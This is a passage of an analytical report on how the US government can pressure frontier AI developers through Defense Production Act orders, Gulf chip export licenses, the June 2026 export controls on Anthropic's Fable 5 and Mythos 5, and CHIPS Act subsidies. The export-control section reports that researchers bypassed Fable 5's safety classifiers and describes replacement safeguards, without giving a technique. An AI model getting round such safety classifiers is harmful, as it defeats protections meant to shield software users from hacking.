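An allocation order could take effect on receipt, but preparing one takes time. In 2020, with most of the government working on the pandemic, four weeks passed between Trump's declaration of an emergency and FEMA's export order. A rated order can also be slow, since a supplier normally has 10 to 15 working days to accept or reject it. A training run might finish before either kind of order could stop it, unless officials knew about it in advance.

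A developer's loss also depends on the order. A company forced to sell Claude would at least be paid, while one that lost its computing capacity could lose months of work on its next model and would probably get nothing in return. It could not recover damages from the host, and a claim against the government would face an unfavorable precedent in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). The government had taken a steel company's entire output during the First World War, and the Supreme Court denied compensation to a customer whose contract became worthless.

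The Act reaches further than contracts, lawful exclusions or clearances, because the government could in theory use it to take away the computers a training run depends on. Even then, a developer could save its partly trained model and resume training once the order ended.

A company could challenge an order in federal district court. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. A company that refused to comply would be in a better position than one fighting an exclusion, because the burden would fall on the government, as it does in ordinary court enforcement. Neither Hegseth nor the Commerce secretary could fine the company or jail its executives, since the Act puts the Attorney General in charge of all litigation. The Justice Department would have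 to persuade a judge to issue an injunction, or file criminal charges and prove a willful violation beyond a reasonable doubt.

Officials could avoid most of that burden by sending the order to the developer's cloud host, which would have no comparable reason to refuse.

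## Chip export licenses for Gulf data centers

Officials rarely allocate goods under the Defense Production Act, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely decides where American chips may go. Running advanced chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh requires prior approval from BIS, which a developer does not need in Texas. Gulf governments have offered American AI companies energy, land and money for very large data centers, so several developers now have plans that depend on that approval.

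### Which chips need a license

BIS category 3A090 covers powerful chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. The main test for the top tier is a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. This score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the newer H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its score 15,832. The GB300, the Nvidia product now going to the Gulf, scores several times higher than the H100. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but American rules still apply because the design and manufacture depend on American technology.

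US regulations require a license to send a top-tier chip to any foreign country, but BIS enforces this only for certain countries, and for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The worldwide requirement comes from a Biden-era framework that BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. A BIS under secretary told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace that framework, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The requirement is still in the regulations, so officials could probably revive it for a data center in Norway or Japan by changing their guidance.

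The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the chip license requirement for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), although since July 2026 it has exempted a list of approved recipients in the UAE. The requirement originally covered both countries because they were in a group that BIS created over concerns about missile technology, which has little to do with AI.

### Who applies and what BIS weighs

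The exporter applies for the license. It can be a chip seller with a foreign customer or an American cloud company shipping servers to its own data center abroad. The application names the goods, the quantity, the recipient and the end users. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide or send the case to the president, but time spent waiting for more information doesn't count, and negotiations between governments can delay a case for much longer.

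Officials mainly worry that chips will be smuggled from the Gulf to China, or that Chinese companies will rent computing time in Gulf data centers. BIS therefore asks how the operator will guard the building, protect its network and check its customers' identities. It also weighs American foreign policy interests, a criterion broad enough to cover almost anything the White House wants from the host government.

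### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was one of the few companies to get chip export licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration. Those licenses let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips there. In September 2025 it became the first company to get such licenses under the second Trump administration, for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s.

That second figure is in A100 equivalents, not physical chips. Microsoft was shipping GB300s, each of which is as fast as roughly 8 to 12 A100s, depending on which of its published speeds is used, so the licenses probably covered between 5,000 and 8,000 physical chips. Based on the ratio of the A100's and H100's performance scores, Microsoft's old and new allowances together equal about 26,000 H100s.

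The licenses carried cybersecurity and national security conditions, which Microsoft called "stringent" but did not publish. More is known about Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company in which it invested $1.5 billion. The two companies consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting the agreement, and promised to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, cybersecurity, technology transfer and customer checks. American officials therefore got commitments from a foreign company that they would have struggled to regulate directly.

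Microsoft credited its compliance work for its early export licenses. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029 and will need more chips every year, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with BIS.

### From the framework to the first chips

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for AI cooperation and a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The computing would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. In exchange for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in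 American data centers.

The framework did not license any chips. Officials held back approvals until the UAE had concrete plans to match its spending on data centers in the Gulf with investment in the United States. *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, puts the reported quota at 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42.

OpenAI was a partner in Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase, but could do little to speed up a negotiation over another government's investments. This differs from the pressure on Anthropic because nobody had accused OpenAI of anything, but a delay meant as punishment would have affected the company in much the same way.

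In October 2025, BIS licensed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American operators in the UAE, but not for G42. In November, it approved sales to G42 and to Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up that year. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would keep monitoring them.

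A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 GB300s need about 70 megawatts before cooling. That is about a third of the 200 megawatts planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE, and a small fraction of what either G42 or Humain wants to build. Because the approvals were small, both companies had to keep returning to Washington for more. The first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the announcement, according to Middle East AI News, which cites the UAE's ambassador in Washington.

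### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced much of this case-by-case system for the UAE and moved the country into a group of close partners. Chip exports there still require a license unless the recipient and every end user are approved entities, which BIS lists in Supplement No. 8. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who qualifies.

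| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, but state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify | None |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| Everyone else, including Anthropic | No | Does not apply |

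Four of the five frontier developers are therefore on the list, with SpaceXAI under its old name. The fifth, Anthropic, was still missing in late August, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), a copy of the regulations.

BIS did not explain how it chose the eight American companies, and the public record does not show why Anthropic was left out. The rule came a month after BIS imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and while the Pentagon's supply chain designation was in force, so the omission may be connected to those actions. Anthropic may also not have asked for a place, since it and OpenAI mostly rent their computing, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. But the list includes Apple, which does not train frontier models, so BIS was not naming only the obvious candidates.

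Being left off the list has little effect on Anthropic for now, because Microsoft already uses its UAE chips to offer Anthropic's models to customers. BIS has generally treated renting out computing time as a service, so the cloud company normally counts as the end user. The omission would matter if Anthropic wanted to install its own servers in the UAE. It could then apply for a license or ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce secretary must decide such a request within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Pentagon has no formal role, which might help Anthropic.

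G42 has a harder condition to meet. It and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their places. (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a summary from the law firm Skadden by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), gives the date as April 10, but the published rule has April 6.) BIS did not define "U.S. company" or set a minimum American shareholding, so its officials will have wide discretion to decide whether a given sale is enough.

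G42 appears to be taking the deadline seriously. Its executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). The export rule could push the UAE's leading AI company, whose controlling figure is the president's brother, toward American ownership. An adviser quoted in the article thought Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement, because Saudi Arabia does not yet have the UAE's status.

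### From granting licenses to keeping names on a list

Under a licensing system, chips cannot leave the United States until officials approve the export, so an official who wants to pressure a company can let its application sit. There may be no decision to challenge and no document that explains the delay.

The list reverses this for the eight American companies, whose chips can move unless officials intervene. To stop the shipments, an official has to do something visible, such as removing a company's name from a published regulation. A company removed during a dispute would have better evidence of retaliation than one waiting on a slow application. But a company that has planned several years of construction around license-free chips has more to lose from removal than it had from one refused license.

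G42 loses its place on the list after April 6 if officials do nothing, which keeps it under something closer to the old system. This also affects OpenAI, because G42 is building the campus where Stargate UAE is located. If G42 counts as a recipient or an end user of the chips there, new shipments would need licenses after that date, even though OpenAI and its partner Oracle would still be on the list. The companies might avoid this by having Oracle take delivery and run the servers, but BIS would have to accept that G42 was only the landlord.

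BIS can also restrict a listed company without removing it from the list, because approval does not override the separate controls on dangerous end uses and end users. Under those controls, BIS can send an "is informed" letter about a particular shipment. The letter must relate to a concern the controls cover, but BIS makes that judgment itself.

The rule also covers only the UAE. X.AI can import chips into Abu Dhabi without a license, but its project with Humain is in Saudi Arabia, where the old system still applies.

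### How much computing is at stake

The announced Gulf projects are very large by local standards. Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in early 2026, less than the 500-megawatt site Elon Musk announced with Humain in November 2025. The important figure for the developers is the share of their own computing that would be in the Gulf.

OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to an investor memo reported by Quartz (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the company has since reached its target of 10 gigawatts in the United States, although much of that is presumably under contract rather than running. If OpenAI used all of Stargate UAE, the full gigawatt would be about 9% of its combined American and UAE capacity, and the first 200 megawatts about 2%. These are upper limits because the site may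 also serve other users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described it as a way to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to advanced models.

Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE are probably a small share of its fleet, though it doesn't publish a total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the UAE chips would be about 1.5% of that. Microsoft supplies much of OpenAI's computing and has many other customers, so the UAE's share of its fleet is probably even smaller. That share could grow, since Microsoft plans more than $5.5 billion of capital spending in the country from 2026 to 2029.

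The Gulf could matter most to SpaceXAI. The company has not published its total computing capacity either, but a completed 500-megawatt Saudi site would be a third of the total if the company has 1 gigawatt at home, and a seventh if it has 3 gigawatts. The first phase is only 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025), and would be under 5% of the total in either case.

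| Project | Planned | First stage | Share of the company's computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE (OpenAI and partners) | 1 GW | 200 MW, due in 2026 | Up to 2% at first, up to 9% when complete |
| Microsoft in the UAE | About 26,000 H100-equivalents licensed by late 2025 | Some running since before 2025 | Probably under 1.5% |
| Humain–xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | 50 MW | Under 5% at first, perhaps 14–33% when complete |

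In October 2026, Humain expanded its Nvidia plans by 84 megawatts, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The 50 megawatts match the first phase that Musk announced, but the customer could be another company. Neither Google nor Meta is a named partner in any of these projects, so being on the list mostly gives them an option to use later.

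### The Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 put Gulf data centers at risk of attack, which export licenses could not prevent. In early March, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon moved its customers' work to other regions, and its services in the area were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target.

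Emirati officials have since begun revising their plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources. The first gigawatt will likely go ahead at the current site with extra protection. The remaining phases will probably be spread across several sites in the country, with air defenses and some buildings underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Humain said it was still on course for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030.

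American companies could spread out without asking for new approvals because BIS approves companies rather than particular addresses. The war has had mixed effects on Washington's leverage. Gulf capacity is now worth less to developers, who have to consider insurance, repairs and the chance of losing a site, so a threat to withhold chips is less effective. But the UAE gained favor in Washington, and BIS cited the country's role in the American campaign against Iran among its reasons for the July rule.

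### Chip licenses and the four tests

Delaying a license takes effect immediately, because a project without one cannot receive its chips. BIS could also remove a company from the list quickly, through a rule like the July one, which took effect on July 10, four days before its publication in the Federal Register. Chips already in the Gulf would generally keep running, but the operator could not replace or add to them without a license.

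A developer loses the most if the government refuses a license after construction has started. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is a $30 billion project. If the partners had spent $6 billion on buildings and power before the chips arrived, and paid 8% a year to finance it, each month of waiting would cost them $40 million in financing alone. They could limit the loss by sending the chips elsewhere. Nvidia's best chips are scarce, so if an export is refused, someone usually installs the chips in another country, possibly the same developer at home if it has the power and buildings. OpenAI has already paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway, which suggests that it can manage without any single foreign site.

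**Reach.** Refusing an export license limits future capacity abroad. It cannot stop a training run in Texas or Tennessee, and might even make more chips available for one. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the Abu Dhabi campus is mainly for serving users within about 3,200 kilometers. If a developer couldn't serve those users locally, it would have to use some of its chips in the United States for them, which could slow training slightly. Licensing would give the government more leverage if developers moved their largest training runs to the Gulf, as a gigawatt site would allow. They would then depend on BIS continuing to grant licenses to expand or replace the machines they train on.

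Companies have little recourse in court against export control decisions, because Congress exempted those decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. BIS relied on the same exemption to issue the July rule without public comment. A company could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic might claim, for example, that BIS left it off the list because of its public statements, but it would need evidence of motive, and the published rule contains none.

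## Export controls on AI models

The Commerce Department's export rules apply to software and technical knowledge as well as hardware. In June 2026 the department used them for the first time to restrict access to frontier AI models.

### The release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

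Officials were uneasy before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had been sharing an earlier Mythos model with selected organizations since April. The administration approved a list of 111 of them, and the company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes these details to the Washington Post. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the release, so the idea predated the warning that prompted action.

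According to Anthropic, officials knew about the release in advance. A source told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected. A person quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that officials had approved the release after testing.

### Thursday and Friday

After the release, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios'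 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to respond as it did.

Accounts of Friday's events differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said Anthropic had described him as being at a wellness retreat, but a source close to the company denied this, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

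David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused. The source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. Its executives did argue that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out.

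Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, "until further notice," to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any "foreign person" access to either model anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump had personally authorized the restriction.

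Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as refugees. The letter therefore covered a Canadian customer in Toronto, a British student in Boston and many of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

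Michael's later claim that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours does not fit this timeline. The letter came more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call and almost three hours after the deadline.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Anthropic on Saturday, and the company sent senior security researchers to Washington. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts say no developer can build today. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

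On June 26 Lutnick partly reversed himself. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, although it was the same underlying model with more safeguards. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

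In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own view of the old safeguards would matter a great deal, since those had alarmed officials.

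Anthropic's promises also went well beyond fixing one flaw. It agreed to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign engineers to work with government testers, set aside significant computing for their research, and tell them about serious bypasses as it finds them. Neither side has said which of these changes persuaded Lutnick. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that this was unclear on the day the restrictions were lifted.

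### Why officials acted

Officials gave several reasons for the order, each implying a different condition for lifting it. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Sacks pointed to the unrepaired bypass and wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations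 about the order.

A new classifier would fix only the bypass. It would do nothing to harden government networks or to undo an earlier leak.

Another reason was mistrust. "They screwed us," an administration official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), complaining that Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that some bypasses were likely, which it considered true of every model on the market, but the official treated the statement as an admission.

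Anthropic tested what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5 and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. For the one flaw where Fable 5 had demonstrated an attack, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. An official answered that other models did not reach Mythos's level. The technical disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Anthropic was describing what this bypass exposed, while the official was describing everything the model could do if a better bypass came along.

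*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling any model with a sensitive capability. The first approach keeps controls rare but requires detailed knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to administer, and Hoefer concedes a serious argument for it, that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so the second approach could cover the whole industry.

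Suspicions of retaliation are reasonable but unproven. The Commerce Department imposed controls only on Anthropic's models, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. The controls lasted 18 days and ended after a technical fix, which is hard to explain if officials mainly wanted to hurt the company. On June 19 Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

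### The legal authority

BIS normally uses confidential "is informed" letters to stop sales to particular buyers. It has sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered every foreign person in the world.

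One of the two authorities Lutnick cited is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The section requires the president to run an interagency process, with public notice and comment, to identify such technologies. The Commerce secretary then sets export controls on those technologies, and may use interim measures such as an "is informed" letter.

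The letter therefore fits the section only if someone had first identified the technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process. That process must also consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology and whether controls would be effective. Anthropic's result with Kimi would have been relevant to both questions.

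At a House hearing in July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He may be right about the usual practice, but that does not settle whether section 4817 requires more.

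The other authority is section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It does not require public notice, but it is a poor basis for an order covering Britain and Canada. Officials could reply that anyone can fake their location online, so only a worldwide rule would keep Chinese intelligence out. That argument has some force for anonymous customers but much less for Anthropic's own employees, whose identities the company knows.

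### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even with valid authority, Commerce can control only exports. The regulations define an export as sending an item abroad or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. A Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights.

Rozenshtein separated three things that Commerce might be controlling:

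| What counts as the export | Who it would affect | How well it fits the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and data centers abroad | Well |
| Particular answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if the answer is technology needed for an item under export control |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly |

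Lutnick's letter could apply to ordinary customers only under the broadest of these readings, which conflicts with the department's past statements. Advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the BIS website, conclude that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that authority.

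Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. A user who gets an answer from Fable 5 learns nothing about its weights or code.

Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling them starts to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the rules on deemed exports exclude even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation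 can be automated and a copy does not need to match the original to be useful.

The argument about particular answers would better support a narrower order. If Fable 5 wrote export-controlled technical information, sending it to a foreign user would clearly release it. But Lutnick did not identify any such information, and an order limited to those answers would have left the model otherwise available. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who analyzed the Defense Production Act threat, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

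### A letter about a model still in training

Americans do not need an export license to train a model in the United States. An export-control letter naming an unfinished model could not, by its own terms, order the developer to stop training it, but it would control who may work on it.

The legal case for restricting researchers' access to a model in training would be stronger than the case for restricting access by Fable 5's customers. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a training run, and a researcher who opens one of those copies has the technology. The developer also could not use the exception for published software, which is a plausible defense for a model already on sale, according to the Harvard essay. The developer might argue that weights resemble object code because people can't read either directly, but the Biden-era framework treated weights as technology that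 BIS could control.

BIS would have to know about a model before it could control its export. Anthropic has promised early access to its most capable models, and the June 2 executive order invites every developer to share theirs up to 30 days before release. By then training has usually ended, though refinement and safety testing often continue.

How much a letter would slow the work depends on how many researchers are foreign persons, and no developer publishes that number. Mentat's *Export controls, turned inward* (2026) says that roughly a third of Anthropic's staff are not U.S. citizens, without giving a source. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, estimated that 63% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees abroad, and 38% had earned them in China. The 63% figure overstates the share of foreign persons because many of those researchers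 have since become citizens. Both figures also include permanent residents, whom the rules do not treat as foreign persons. A letter would bar perhaps between a sixth and a third of a developer's researchers, though this is a guess.

Losing a sixth of the researchers would not simply slow the work by a sixth, because some jobs depend on very few people. Suppose that a training run needs ten specialist jobs and that two people can do each one. If a letter bars a share f of the staff at random, the chance that at least one job has nobody left is:

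1 − (1 − f²)^10

The chance is about 25% if a sixth of the staff are barred and about 69% if a third are. A cautious developer might then pause the run until it had trained replacements or obtained licenses, which could take weeks. It could resume from a saved copy, so it would lose time but not the model.

Under the June order, Anthropic's foreign employees had no authorization to use Mythos 5 for two weeks, or Fable 5 for 18 days, and the company still produced a new classifier in that time. A lab can evidently complete an urgent, limited project under such a rule. Training a frontier model takes far more people and time, however. Developers also use their best models for their own engineering, so barred staff would work more slowly on everything else too.

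A longer ban would do more damage by causing resignations. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). There is no public evidence yet that they did. But an engineer on a work visa who can't open her own project has little reason to wait months for a license, and if she leaves, lifting the order will not bring her back. A letter covering a developer's weights and training code could probably delay its next model by months if it stayed in force long enough, but it could not stop a developer with enough American staff that was willing to reorganize.

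### The four tests for a model control

Export controls have worked faster than any other tool the government has used on a frontier developer. Lutnick's letter came a day after Jassy called Bessent, and both models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The order's direct cost to Anthropic was moderate. The company had reported sales at a rate of $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The order probably interrupted only a small part of those sales, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and the older models remained available. If Anthropic lost 5% of its sales for 18 days, the loss was about $116 million. A negative reaction from investors could cost more, since the company had just filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $965 billion, and a 1% fall would erase nearly $10 billion.

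A second letter might do less damage to sales, because Anthropic could keep a controlled model online for Americans if it can verify users' citizenship and nationality. Its privacy policy now says that it may collect this information, as HSF Kramer (2026) noted. But an order that affected only foreigners might last longer. The June shutdown also cut off American companies and the cybersecurity experts who defend them, and their complaints gave officials a reason to settle quickly.

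Export controls also give the government leverage over other developers, who fear receiving a similar letter. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review. Axios quoted a person familiar with the episode calling it "a de-facto licensing regime". Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request.

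Section 4821 of title 50 exempts these letters from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, as it does chip-licensing decisions. A company challenging a letter in court therefore can't win by showing that Commerce misjudged the danger or failed to explain itself, the arguments that most often defeat agencies. It must show that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers.

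A company that claims an export control exceeds the Commerce Department's statutory authority faces a demanding test. In 2020 the department put Changji Esquel Textile, a Chinese yarn maker, on its trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not let the department blacklist anyone for human rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the listing because Esquel had not shown that the department had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute. Anthropic could have argued that an order covering access to a service goes beyond a power over exports, but a judge might have called that a reasonable disagreement about the word "release" and left the order in place.

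A First Amendment claim would avoid this difficulty. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the old encryption controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not decide whether officials may control a particular program for security reasons, and no appeals court has ruled on whether a model's answers are protected speech.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to set the order aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority under the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government grounds to argue that the case was moot.

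Anthropic could also have ignored the letter and raised its objections as a defense. Few executives would try this, because willful violations of the Act carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the Defense Production Act's penalties. The company negotiated instead and got its models back in 18 days. In March, Judge Lin had taken 17 days to grant it an injunction under a law that allowed ordinary judicial review.

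## CHIPS Act subsidies, government shareholdings and chip tariffs

The Commerce Department also helps set tariffs and, under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. In both roles it deals mainly with chip companies. No frontier developer has received a factory award, so an official who wanted to use the subsidies against one would have to go through its suppliers.

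### How an award works

Congress appropriated $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. By July 2026 Commerce had promised 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit.

The Commerce Department pays a CHIPS Act subsidy in stages, as the company proves it has met agreed milestones such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum production level. The company can miss a milestone's expected completion date without penalty, but it loses that milestone's payment if it misses the later due date. The project also has a clawback date, after which Commerce may demand back what it has already paid if the project is unfinished.

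The Act also bars recipients from materially expanding their chipmaking in China for ten years after an award, and Commerce can recover the full award if they do. In early 2025 Trump officials were concerned about companies that took subsidies and then expanded overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reviewing CHIPS Act awards, upcoming payments possibly delayed*. Its example was Intel, which had announced a $300 million investment in a Chinese packaging and testing plant.

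These are the four largest awards:

| Recipient | Direct funding | What it supplies for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Processors that run alongside AI chips in servers |
| TSMC | Up to $6.6 billion | Manufacturing of most leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's |
| Micron | Up to $6.2 billion | Memory for AI chips |
| Samsung | Up to $4.7 billion | Memory for AI chips, and some manufacturing for other chip designers |

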